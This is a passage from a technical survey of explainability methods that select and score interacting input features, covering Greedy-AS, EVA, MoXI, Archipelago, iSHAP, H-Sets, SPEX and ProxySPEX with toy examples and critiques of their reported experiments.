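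The number of subsets also limits how finely Greedy-AS can divide an image. On MNIST, the first regression estimates 785 coefficients, one for each pixel plus a constant, so 5,000 subsets are enough. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixels, and a regression on 5,000 subsets cannot determine that many coefficients. Hsieh and colleagues must therefore have grouped the pixels, but their paper doesn't explain how.

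The leave-one-out time suggests that the ImageNet features were regions rather than single pixels. Leaving one out took 0.849 seconds per photograph. Testing every pixel separately in that time would have required about 59,000 model evaluations per second, far too many for a network of this kind on that card. Several hundred regions would be much more realistic. Squares of 8 × 8 pixels, for example, would give 784 regions, as many as there are pixels in an MNIST image. If so, the ImageNet results show how well Greedy-AS selects regions, but not how well it selects single pixels.

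The regression doesn't depend on adversarial attacks. With an ordinary value function v, 5,000 subsets take 5,000 model evaluations, still more than the 1,275 that plain greedy search needs to order 50 regions completely. Greedy-AS would have to use far fewer subsets or add several regions per step to bring its number of evaluations close to that of plain greedy search.

### Large groups get small scores

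Averaging over random subsets reveals the pair in function A, but it works less well for larger groups. Suppose k features are worth w together and nothing unless all of them are present. Each of them has a marginal gain of w if the other k − 1 are already there, and 0 otherwise. A random subset contains all the others with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, so the feature's Banzhaf value is

w / 2ᵏ⁻¹.

Suppose four features are worth 3 together but nothing unless all four are present, and four independent features are worth 0.5 each. With a budget of four, the best choice is the first group. Each of its members has a Banzhaf value of 3/8 = 0.375, while each independent feature has 0.5, so Greedy-AS selects an independent feature. This doesn't change the other scores, so it selects the remaining independent features in the next three steps and ends with a value of 2. Repeating the regression would help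 only after the search had selected a member of the group. The scores of the remaining members would then rise to 0.75, then to 1.5 and 3 as more members were selected.

More generally, a group of k features jointly worth w is better than k independent features worth s each if w is greater than ks. Greedy-AS selects the group only if w is greater than 2ᵏ⁻¹s. For pairs, both thresholds are 2s, so Greedy-AS chooses correctly. For groups of four, the group is better above 4s, but Greedy-AS selects it only above 8s. For groups of ten, these thresholds are 10s and 512s. When the group acts as a product, Greedy PIG gives each member a first-round score of w/k, so it chooses correctly between the two groups at every size. In the example, it gives each member of the group a score of 0.75, which is higher than the 0.5 for each independent feature.

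Duplicates also get small scores, as they do in Greedy PIG. If the four features in the first group are duplicates worth 3, each has a marginal gain of 3 only when the other three are absent, so its Banzhaf value is again 0.375. Greedy-AS then selects the four independent features and reaches 2, while plain greedy search reaches 4.5.

As in Greedy PIG, adding several features at once can bring in redundant ones. On MNIST, each step adds about 39 pixels, and the method can't account for overlap among them until the next step.

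### Cancelling effects

In function C, the gains of features 1 and 2 cancel, so both coefficients are zero. Greedy-AS still ends with a best pair, because it selects feature 3 first and then has to choose between features 1 and 2. If there were a fourth feature that always added 0.1, the search would select features 3 and 4, which are worth 1.1 together, although {1, 3} is worth 4. With a budget of one, Greedy-AS selects feature 3, worth 1, although feature 1 alone is worth 3.

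This kind of cancellation can't occur with the robustness criteria if the program computes D(S) exactly. Allowing another feature to change never makes the attacker's task harder, because the attacker can leave that feature alone. D(S) therefore never rises as S grows, so no two marginal gains have opposite signs. Cancellation can occur when the regression uses an ordinary value function, where adding a feature can raise the output in one context and lower it in another.

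### Sampling noise

Because the regression uses only a sample of subsets, each coefficient also contains random error. Its standard error is about 2σ/√M, where M is the number of subsets and σ measures how far the actual values typically lie from the fitted formula. For 5,000 subsets, this is 0.028σ.

Suppose σ is as large as the group's value w. For a group of four, each member's coefficient is 0.125w, more than four standard errors above zero. For a group of six, it is 0.031w, about one standard error above zero. If all the other features had true coefficients of zero, chance alone would put the top 5 per cent of their estimates more than 1.6 standard errors above zero, so a typical member of the group of six would not be selected. A group of ten would be almost undetectable, since only about five of the 5,000 subsets would contain all its members.

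Errors in the attack add to the noise. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proposes another regression-based estimator of Banzhaf values and, in one experiment, tests it with random noise that affects only the subsets containing a chosen feature. The new estimator is the most accurate when this noise is small, but no better than simpler ones when the noise is large. Better sampling therefore may not help much if the attack gives unreliable distances. Averaging over more subsets also does not remove PGD's errors, because PGD can overestimate D(S) but never underestimate it.

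Sampling noise may partly explain why Greedy-AS explanations are unstable. Hsieh and colleagues measured how much the set of top 20 per cent of pixels can change when an MNIST image changes by a distance of up to 0.1. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different set), Greedy-AS scored 0.61, compared with 0.31 for leaving one out and 0.85 for choosing pixels at random. They think the model's own sensitivity to small changes is responsible. But two runs on the same image would also differ if they drew different subsets, and only repeated runs could separate the two causes.

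### Replacing attacks with verified bounds

In *Don't Lie to Me!*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) criticize Greedy-AS for its computing time and its reliance on attacks. They say each explanation requires more than 50,000 attacks, which matches ten regressions with 5,000 subsets each. They also point out that a failed attack doesn't prove that no successful perturbation exists.

Their alternative, EVA, uses verified perturbation analysis, which calculates limits on the network's outputs that hold for every perturbation up to a given size, rather than testing individual perturbations. EVA scores a region by how much the worst case improves when that region stays fixed and everything else may change. It scores each feature singly and does not recompute the scores after each selection. The guarantee holds only for fairly small networks. For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues estimate the limits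 in an intermediate layer by sampling, which gives up the guarantee.

They also ran Greedy-AS on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The table compares the two methods on necessity, using Fel and colleagues' scale, which differs from the scale in the earlier table.

| Dataset | Greedy-AS necessity (lower is better) | EVA necessity (lower is better) | Greedy-AS seconds per image | EVA seconds per image |
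|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 9.2 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet | 0.612 | 0.758 | 180 | 65 |

Greedy-AS had the best necessity score on all three datasets, out of nine methods on MNIST and 11 on the other two, but it did poorly on most other measures. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, EVA's necessity score was fairly close, and EVA took at most a few thousandths as long to run.

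Fel and colleagues argue that the necessity scores favour Greedy-AS because the same PGD attack is used to select the features and to evaluate them. Greedy-AS may choose features on which PGD succeeds easily, even if another attack could change the prediction just as easily through other features. The same objection applies to the original comparison by Hsieh and colleagues, but less strongly to their ablation, because plain greedy search and the single regression used the same attack as Greedy-AS.

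## Testing pairs of features before building a set

Greedy-AS can't distinguish function A from function B until it has selected feature 1 or 2. The interaction between these two features is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. It is 3 in A, −3 in B and −6 in C, so measuring it distinguishes the functions before any feature is selected.

The main obstacle is the number of pairs. For n features there are n(n − 1)/2, which is 1,225 for 50 image regions and about 11 billion for the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet photograph. A pair may also interact in one context, meaning the other features present during the test, but not in another. Any method that tests pairs therefore has to choose which pairs to test and in which contexts.

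### MoXI

MoXI (short for "Model eXplanation by Interactions") selects image patches by adding up each patch's own effect and its interaction with the patches already selected. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, start from the Shapley value but drop the average over subsets. Their "self-context" Shapley value of patch b is its gain when added alone. Their self-context interaction treats the selected set S as one feature and pairs it with b in an empty context. MoXI adds the patch with the highest sum of the two:

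[v({b}) − v(∅)] + [v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S) − v({b}) + v(∅)] = v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S).

The sum is the marginal gain of b, so MoXI is greedy forward selection on v. Sumiyasu and colleagues say the algorithm "seems trivial in hindsight" and present the derivation as its justification.

The derivation also shows that greedy search considers only interactions with features it has already selected. This is enough to avoid the duplicate in function B, because feature 2's interaction of −3 with feature 1 cancels its own gain of 3. In function A, MoXI starts with feature 3 and has chosen its pair before it tests features 1 and 2 together.

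A second version of MoXI starts from the complete image and removes patches one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal leaves the lowest output. It has the opposite weakness. In A, it removes features 1 and 3, which brings the output to 0, the lowest output possible after two removals. In B, removing feature 1 or 2 alone changes nothing, so it removes feature 3 first. After the second removal the output is still 3, although removing features 1 and 2 would have left 1.

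Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ViT-T, a small vision transformer, had classified correctly. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, here 196 in a 14 × 14 grid, and can skip masked patches, so they don't need a baseline. The table shows how often the model still classified the images correctly. Grad-CAM and attention rollout build heat maps from the network's internal activity.

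| Method | Accuracy with 4% of the image visible (higher is better) | Accuracy with 10% hidden (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MoXI | 90% | 16% |
| Shapley value | 25% | – |
| Attention rollout | 4% | about 79% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | about 79% |

Four per cent of the image is about eight patches. The margin over Shapley values is very large, but Sumiyasu and colleagues estimated those values from only 200 random samples, so noise may explain some of the margin.

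*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* also includes a test designed for interactions. Each image contains four handwritten digits, and the model has to add up the distinct ones, so 8, 8, 5 and 2 make 15. Scoring each digit alone would select both 8s first, while MoXI selects an 8 and then the 5. MoXI was more accurate than single-patch scores with two or three digits visible. However, according to the supplement, every test image had its largest digit twice, the most favourable case for using interactions. The test shows that MoXI handles redundancy, as in function B, but not whether it handles synergy.

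Ordering all 196 patches takes up to 196 × 197/2 = 19,306 model evaluations, but finding the first eight takes only 1,540. Adding two patches at a time would find the pair in A, but would raise the total for a full ordering to about 632,000. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) extends the approach to object detectors and allows r patches per step. The number of evaluations grows as nʳ⁺¹/r, and the paper reports that r = 1 is sufficient in practice.

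### Separating detection from scoring

Another approach looks for interacting pairs before selecting any features. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) introduced Archipelago in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*. The method first detects which features interact, then scores each interacting group as a whole.

Archipelago uses interactions only to form groups, then gives each group I the score v(I), because the size of an interaction is a poor measure of what a group contributes. In a review that calls a film "bad, terrible, awful, horrible", each further insult adds less than it would alone. The interaction between "bad" and "awful" is therefore positive, although together they make the review more negative. In function B the signs are reversed, since the interaction is −3 but the pair has a score of 3.

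Archipelago detects interactions by testing every pair of features in two contexts, with all other features present and with all of them masked. It squares the two interaction values, so that opposite signs can't cancel, and averages them. It then merges the strongest pairs that share a feature, so {1, 2} and {2, 3} become {1, 2, 3}. Testing all pairs of 50 features takes about 2,550 model evaluations, twice as many as a full greedy ordering on v.

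### Dividing the features into groups

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, turn the choice of groups into an optimization problem. Their method, iSHAP, puts every feature into exactly one group and looks for the division that minimizes

(v(N) − Σ v(G))² + λ · (number of pairs of features that share a group),

where the sum runs over the groups G. The first term is small if the groups' separate values add up to the prediction. The second penalizes large groups, since otherwise a single group containing every feature would always be a perfect solution.

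In function A, the three features taken separately are worth 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, while the full set is worth 4, so the squared error is 9. The groups {1, 2} and {3} are worth 3 + 1 = 4, which leaves no error and a penalty of λ. The same division is best in B and C, provided λ is less than 9. iSHAP also reports each group's value minus the sum of its members' separate values, which distinguishes the three functions. For a pair, this difference is the interaction between its two features with all other features masked.

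The number of ways to divide features into groups grows very quickly, reaching 115,975 for ten features, so iSHAP first rules out groups whose members show no sign of interacting. It draws random subsets that include each feature with probability 1/2, as Greedy-AS does, and runs the model on each, replacing masked features with values drawn from the data. For every pair, it sorts the results into four categories, according to whether both features, only the first, only the second or neither was present. It uses the average result in each category to calculate the pair's average interaction over random contexts. Every pair uses the same model evaluations, so the number of evaluations needn't grow with the number of pairs.

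iSHAP then uses Welch's t-test to check whether the average interaction differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If it does, iSHAP connects the two features in a graph. Features can share a group only if a chain of connections links them. With the threshold of 0.01 that Xu and colleagues use in their synthetic tests, about one non-interacting pair in 100 is connected by chance. For 100 features, there could be about 50 false connections, so the objective still has to filter them out.

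Within these limits, iSHAP can check every permitted division of up to 32 features within an hour. A greedy version handles hundreds of features. It starts with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most improves the objective, stopping when no merge helps.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on artificial functions whose true groups they knew. The greedy version was almost as accurate as the exact one, and both were more accurate than NSHAP, which gives a separate score to every subset. Removing the pair test made the search slower and less accurate. With the test, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false groups, was 47 per cent higher for the greedy version and 20 per cent higher for the exact one.

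The test probably improves accuracy because the objective compares only one sum with one prediction, and many wrong divisions can match by accident. A division can even match perfectly and still miss interactions. Suppose features 1 and 2 are worth 3 together but nothing alone, and features 3 and 4 are duplicates, worth 3 either alone or together. All four are worth 6, and their separate values also add up to 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. The objective therefore favors four separate features, although both pairs interact and the test would have connected them.

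On real data, Xu and colleagues checked whether explanations of two examples could predict the model's output for a mixture of the two. On a credit dataset, iSHAP explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the output, while the other methods explained 60 to 70 per cent. However, they redrew any mixture that split up iSHAP's feature groups, because its explanations couldn't be used to predict the output for those mixtures, so the comparison leaves out the cases hardest for iSHAP.

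In one case study, a model predicted that a 55-year-old patient with COVID-19, diabetes and hypertension would survive. In SHAP's single-feature scores, hypertension raised the chance of survival by 7.1 percentage points, although it is a known risk factor. iSHAP grouped hypertension with age and diabetes. Xu and colleagues explain that diabetes and hypertension do less harm to a 55-year-old than to the older patients who make up most of the data.

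### Does a larger interaction show up in its pairs?

Archipelago, iSHAP and the more recent H-Sets build larger groups from pairs, on the assumption that if several features interact as a group, the pairs within the group interact too. The next section describes a similar hierarchy in language models. We can test this assumption on two functions of three features. The conjunction equals 3 if all three features are present, parity equals 3 if an odd number are present, and both equal 0 otherwise. The table shows the interaction between features 1 and 2 in each function.

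| Context | Conjunction | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 3 masked | 0 | −6 |
| Feature 3 present | 3 | 6 |
| Average of the two | 1.5 | 0 |
| Average of the squares | 4.5 | 36 |

The idea is correct if one tests each pair in every context. The interaction among three features equals the interaction between two of them with the third present minus their interaction with the third masked. This is 3 − 0 = 3 for the conjunction and 6 − (−6) = 12 for parity. If the difference isn't zero, the pair must interact in at least one of the two contexts. But testing every context would mean evaluating every subset, which these methods are designed to avoid.

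iSHAP averages over random contexts, so it detects the conjunction but not parity, where the two interactions cancel. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can wrongly exclude such pairs. The average also shrinks as a conjunction gets larger, as the coefficients in Greedy-AS do. For k features jointly worth w, it is w/2ᵏ⁻². With ten features, that is less than half a per cent of w.

Archipelago detects both functions, and its two contexts also work for larger groups. Every pair in a conjunction of any size interacts when all other features are present, and every pair in a group of duplicates interacts when all others are masked. Tsang and colleagues tested this on functions with 40 features that contained conjunctions of up to 20. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while most of the other detectors did little better than chance. A random context contains the other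 18 members of a 20-feature conjunction only once in about 262,000 draws, so averaging over random contexts had almost no chance of detecting such a pair. However, Tsang and colleagues designed these functions to suit Archipelago's two contexts.

Archipelago fails on other functions. Suppose the output is 3 if features 1, 2 and 3 are present and features 4, 5 and 6 are all masked, and 0 otherwise. Changing any two features of the complete input or the fully masked one leaves the output at 0, so every pair scores zero in both contexts. Tsang and colleagues assume that outputs don't depend on such mixtures of present and masked features, since a masked feature should carry no meaning. Features 1, 2 and 3 also add nothing to the original prediction, but a search for the best three features to keep should still find them.

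Detecting the right pairs may not be enough either. In the conjunction, iSHAP's test connects all three features, and the exact search puts them into one group if λ is below 3. The greedy version starts with three separate features and an error of 9. Any merged pair still has a value of 0, so merging leaves the error at 9 and adds a penalty, and the search stops. The experiments by Xu and colleagues wouldn't show this problem clearly. Many of their artificial groups were products of variables whose averages were mostly well above zero, so two members of a group of three already produced part of its effect.

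### H-Sets: pairs from second derivatives

Testing every pair of pixels by masking would take billions of model evaluations. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use second derivatives instead. These measure how much one pixel's slope depends on another pixel's value, so they are a version of the pairwise interaction for small changes, with every other pixel left as it is. The matrix of all these derivatives, the Hessian, would have about 23 billion entries for an ImageNet photograph, so H-Sets computes only the rows it needs:

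1. Divide the image into segments with Segment Anything.
2. Choose the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score in a segment as the seed.
3. Compute the seed's row of the Hessian and add the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold, 0.5 by default.
4. Repeat step 3 from the added pixels until the set reaches its size limit, which is 2,000 for ImageNet.
5. Start again in another segment, until there are five sets.

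Piecewise linear networks have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so Mehrotra and colleagues first replace the network's sharp corners with smooth curves.

In differentiable versions of the small functions, this procedure detects both the three-feature conjunction and parity, because the second derivatives at the complete input are 3 and 6. It keeps only positive entries, so it can't group the duplicates in B, whose second derivative is −3. For real pixels, the sign is also hard to interpret. A positive entry indicates synergy if both pixels are brighter or both are darker than the baseline, but redundancy if one is brighter and the other darker.

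H-Sets then scores each set by drawing random subsets of its pixels and summing how steeply the output changes as each subset moves away from the baseline. The sum takes absolute values and doesn't subtract the effects of smaller subsets, so pixels whose effects are purely additive also get a positive score, although Mehrotra and colleagues say the score captures the set's interaction effect.

*H-Sets* evaluates the resulting heat maps with ROAD, which removes the most important pixels first, fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels, and measures how far the model's output falls. The table gives the scores on ImageNet (higher is better). DeepLIFT, which appears only in the paper's supplement, compares the network's activity on the image with its activity on a reference image and does not test pairs.

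| Model explained | Integrated gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

On all four networks, H-Sets beats the other methods that use interactions, but DeepLIFT beats H-Sets on two of them. The comparison is also unfair to MoXI, because ROAD removes pixels and Mehrotra and colleagues ran the version of MoXI that adds patches instead of the one designed for removal.

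It isn't clear how much of H-Sets' performance comes from the pair search. Changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 barely affected the scores on MobileNet, and reducing the size limit from 2,000 to 250 raised the ROAD score from 0.37 to 0.42. The choice of seed matters more. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, H-Sets scored 0.60 to 0.65 with its usual seeds and 0.49 to 0.57 with random ones. Integrated gradients, which supplies the usual seeds, scored 0.56 to 0.61 alone. A more direct test of the pair search would grow sets of the same size around the same seeds without using second derivatives.

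H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet photograph, depending on the network. MoXI took 10 to 21 seconds, Archipelago 8 to 14, and integrated gradients at most a quarter of a second. Like Greedy PIG, H-Sets needs the model's gradients, and Mehrotra and colleagues say that adapting it to vision transformers would not be straightforward.

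## ProxySPEX: fitting a regression that contains the interactions

The regression in Greedy-AS misses every value of function A by 0.75, because features 1 and 2 contribute only as a pair and the regression has no term for pairs. With an extra term that equals 1 when both features are present, it would fit A exactly. A regression with such terms can estimate many interactions from the same random masks, without a separate test for each pair. It is hard to know which terms to include, so *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) uses decision trees to select them, and uses the result to explain language models on inputs with hundreds of words.

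### LASSO and the number of terms

The simplest version of this approach is LASSO, a form of linear regression that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. As in Greedy-AS, one runs the model on random subsets S of the features, and bᵢ records whether S includes feature i. LASSO then chooses the constant c and the coefficients wᵢ that minimize

Σ_S [v(S) − c − Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

The second part penalizes large coefficients, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features. If only a few features matter, LASSO can often find them with fewer masks than there are features.

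A regression can include interactions by adding a term bᵢbⱼ for each pair of features, a term bᵢbⱼbₖ for each group of three, and so on up to order d. With n features, the number of terms grows roughly as nᵈ. For 100 features, there are 5,051 terms up to pairs, 166,751 up to groups of three and about 79 million up to groups of five. The main obstacle is computation, since with 10,000 masks and 79 million terms, the regression would have to process a table of about 790 billion entries. The number of masks is less of a problem because, under favourable conditions, LASSO needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of terms.

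Faith-Shap (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) extends the Shapley value to groups of features and includes every interaction up to a chosen order. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting computation as a LASSO problem over all these terms and notes that benchmarks for such methods stop at about 20 features. The paper's own method, also called SPEX (short for "spectral explainer"), writes the value function in a different form so that it can find the large terms without listing the others.

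### The Fourier expansion

Any value function is a sum of parity functions, one for each subset T of the features. The parity function of T equals 1 if the input keeps an even number of the features in T, and −1 if it keeps an odd number. The sum is

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T),

where the numbers F(T) are the Fourier coefficients:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S).

F(T) is half the difference between the average of v over subsets with an even number of features from T and its average over subsets with an odd number. In function A, the subsets with both or neither of features 1 and 2 have values 0, 1, 3 and 4, which average 2. Those with exactly one have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. The coefficient for the pair is therefore (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

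| Fourier coefficient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (empty set) | 1.25 | 2.75 | 2 |
| Feature 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

All the other coefficients are zero. A and B have the same single-feature coefficients, and only the sign of the pair coefficient separates synergy from redundancy. In C, the single-feature coefficients for features 1 and 2 are zero, and their whole effect is in the pair coefficient.

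A single feature's coefficient is −1/2 times its Banzhaf value, so a feature that raises the output has a negative coefficient. A pair's coefficient is one quarter of the pair's average interaction across all contexts.

The squares of the coefficients, leaving out the constant, add up to the variance of v over all subsets. A regression without interactions can explain at most the single-feature coefficients' share of that variance, however many masks it is fitted on. This share is 71 per cent in A and B (1.375 of 1.9375) and 10 per cent in C.

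One could also expand v in AND terms, such as bᵢbⱼ. A then needs only two terms, 3b₁b₂ + b₃, and is easier to read. But an AND coefficient for k features is a signed sum of 2ᵏ model outputs, so independent errors in the outputs add up. For five features, the coefficient's typical error is √32, or about 5.7, times that of one output. Kang and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm based on AND terms failed in practice for this reason. They estimate Fourier coefficients, where small errors stay small, and then convert the result to AND terms.

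### SPEX

SPEX draws eight random groups of features and makes a mask from each of their 256 possible combinations. It then computes 256 sums from the model's outputs on these masks, and each Fourier coefficient of v contributes to exactly one sum. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large, in which case many of the sums contain just one large coefficient.

SPEX then finds out which features that coefficient belongs to. It repeats the 256 masks with a chosen group of features switched from kept to masked or from masked to kept. The coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its features are in the switched group, so each repetition shows whether that number is odd or even. Seven repetitions are enough to identify a single feature among 100, one for each binary digit of the feature's number. For interactions of up to five features, SPEX chooses the groups using an error-correcting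 code, the kind that lets a radio receiver reconstruct a message despite noise. It then subtracts the coefficients it has identified from the other sums, which may reveal more coefficients.

SPEX does this three times with different random groups, so it needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n model evaluations. For 100 features that is about 25,000, though Butler and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000. Either number is far smaller than the 79 million interactions, but it is still a lot of computation to explain one answer from a large language model.

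Kang and colleagues report that SPEX predicts the outputs of language models on masked inputs up to 20 per cent better than single-feature methods. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds the double negative "never fails", whereas single-feature methods score both words as positive. Questions in the HotpotQA dataset require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one 128-sentence example, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

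*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), which assesses SPEX on HotpotQA, objects that complex logical interactions between words or phrases are hard for researchers to interpret and don't correspond directly to existing knowledge. Kang and colleagues also name interpretation as a limitation.

### How ProxySPEX works

ProxySPEX replaces SPEX's specially designed masks with random ones and fits a surrogate model to the outputs. It assumes that few interactions matter and also that they are hierarchical, meaning that a large coefficient for a group usually comes with large coefficients for some of its subsets.

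1. Draw random subsets that include each feature with probability 1/2, and run the model on each.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the results. A decision tree predicts the output by asking a series of questions about which features are present. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the error that the earlier trees leave.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, and keep only the largest.
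4. Optionally, estimate the kept coefficients again by regression on the same masks, if this improves predictions on masks left out of the fit.
5. To find the most influential features, search for the best subset according to the surrogate, using integer programming.

Step 3 works from the ends of each tree towards its root. Suppose a tree first asks whether feature i is present, and let L be the coefficients of the branch where it is masked and R those of the branch where it is kept. Then for every subset T of the other features,

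F(T) = [L(T) + R(T)]/2 and F(T ∪ {i}) = [L(T) − R(T)]/2.

For example, a tree for the pair in function A predicts 0 if feature 1 is masked. If feature 1 is kept, the tree splits on feature 2 and predicts 3 if feature 2 is also kept and 0 if it is masked. This second split gives R a constant of 1.5 and a coefficient of −1.5 for feature 2, while L is zero everywhere. Combining L and R gives coefficients of −0.75 for feature 1, −0.75 for feature 2 and 0.75 for the pair, as in the table.

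A tree of depth d has at most 4ᵈ nonzero coefficients, and the coefficients of several trees add together. In experiments by Butler and colleagues, about 200 coefficients predicted the outputs as well as the complete set did. This roughly agrees with *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which cites a typical range of 50 to 150 interactions per input, although it counts AND and OR terms instead of parity terms.

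### Which interactions the trees find

A tree grows greedily, splitting at each node on the presence of the feature that most reduces the squared error of its predictions. Splitting first on feature i reduces the mean squared error over all subsets by F({i})². In function A, the reduction is 0.5625 for feature 1 or 2 and 0.25 for feature 3, so the tree starts with feature 1 or 2. If it starts with feature 1, then on the branch where feature 1 is present, feature 2 makes a difference of 3. Splitting on feature 2 there reduces the branch's error by 2.25, so the tree does this next and captures the interaction between the two features.

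In function C, splitting on feature 1 or 2 first does not reduce the error. A split on one of them helps only after a split on the other. With hundreds of features and a limited number of masks, many irrelevant features will look slightly better than these two by chance. A few thousand trees may still find a pair by luck. For a pure parity of five features, a tree must split on four of them in a row before a split on the fifth reduces the error. If those four are picked at random from 256 features, all four are right about once in 35 million tries.

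Butler and colleagues tested both cases on artificial functions. One was a sum of ten parity terms, each over a group of five features, with no terms for smaller subsets of those groups. Boosted trees did poorly on it. The other function also had terms for every smaller subset of each group, and there boosted trees did far better than LASSO, random forests or neural networks. Random forests also consist of decision trees, but they average trees that are each fit to the whole function, whereas boosting can fit different trees to different groups.

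SPEX does not have this difficulty with parity, because it identifies each coefficient without building it up from smaller ones. A pure parity of five features is easy for SPEX because there is only one large coefficient to find.

Hierarchy is not always enough for the trees either. If k features contribute w when all are present and nothing otherwise, every subset of them has a coefficient of size w/2ᵏ. The group is perfectly hierarchical, but with ten features each coefficient is less than a thousandth of w, which leaves almost no signal for choosing the trees' first split. Greedy-AS struggles with large groups for the same reason.

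### Are the interactions in language models hierarchical?

Butler and colleagues measure hierarchy with a direct subset rate. They take the feature sets with the k largest coefficients, remove each feature in turn from each set, and calculate the proportion of the resulting smaller sets that are also among the k. The rate is the average of these proportions. For example, if the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets score 1 (the empty set by convention) and the last scores 1/2, because {1} is on the list but {3} is not. The rate is 3.5/4, or 87.5 per cent.

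The ProxySPEX paper ran SPEX on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until its coefficients explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in the model's outputs. The direct subset rate was above 80 per cent in both tasks, regardless of how many coefficients were kept.

Single features inflate this figure, because each one scores 1 automatically whenever the empty set is on the list. The rate for function C's three nonzero coefficients is 67 per cent, even though its only interaction has no smaller parts. If 80 of the 100 largest coefficients belonged to single features, the rate would be at least 80 per cent even if no interaction were hierarchical.

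A second measure in the paper gives better support. A coefficient passes if its features can be added one at a time, in some order, so that every intermediate set also has one of the k largest coefficients. Nearly 100 per cent of the coefficients passed. Single features again pass automatically, but with a pass rate this high, nearly all the interactions must pass too, unless there are very few of them.

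All these measurements use interactions that SPEX recovered, so they could be skewed if SPEX favours hierarchical ones. SPEX has no obvious bias of this kind, because its decoding gives no preference to an interaction whose parts it has already found. But its settings suit interactions of up to about five features, so it may miss larger ones. The unexplained variance, up to 10 per cent, could also contain many small interactions without a hierarchy. A cleaner test would use inputs of about 20 words and run a small model on all the million or so subsets, which would give every coefficient exactly.

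The Fourier expansion itself also produces some of the hierarchy. In function A, features 1 and 2 have no effect alone, yet both have coefficients as large as the pair's. Any group of features that has an effect only when all are present, and any group of duplicates, gives all its subsets coefficients of equal size. So a high rate doesn't mean that the parts of an interaction have effects of their own. This doesn't matter for ProxySPEX, since the trees need only the coefficients.

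### Faithfulness on four datasets

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO and SPEX on three text datasets and one of captioned photographs. They used αn log₂ n masks, with α equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8. A 256-word review at α = 8 therefore requires 8 × 256 × 8 = 16,384 model evaluations. The last column of the table gives the range for each dataset at α = 8.

| Dataset | Features | Features per input | Masks at α = 8 |
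|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (film reviews) | words | 256–512 | 16,384–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–128 | 3,072–7,168 |
| DROP (questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic) | words | 256–512 | 16,384–36,864 |
| MS-COCO (captioned photographs) | image patches and words | 60–85 | about 2,800–4,400 |

For film reviews, Butler and colleagues explained DistilBERT, a small language model, using its score for a positive review as the value function. For HotpotQA and DROP, they explained Llama models and measured how readily the model would still produce its original answer. These models have 8 billion parameters according to the main text but 3 billion according to the appendix. For MS-COCO, they explained CLIP. They used 20 film reviews and 50 examples from each of the other three datasets.

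The experiments measured faithfulness by R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate predicts, on 1,000 new random masks per example. On average across the datasets, ProxySPEX scored about 15 to 25 per cent higher than LASSO, depending on the number of masks used for fitting. As that number grew, ProxySPEX kept improving but LASSO stopped, as expected of a regression without interactions. SPEX matched LASSO only with the larger numbers of masks. LASSO was a reasonable baseline because common single-feature methods such as SHAP had done much worse in the SPEX experiments, with R² below zero.

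The main claim of Butler and colleagues is that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model evaluations as SPEX for equally faithful explanations, which they show for film reviews and captioned photographs. The speedup is smaller because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX with DistilBERT and five times as fast with CLIP. The speedup should grow with the size of the explained model, because evaluating it then takes up more of the total time.

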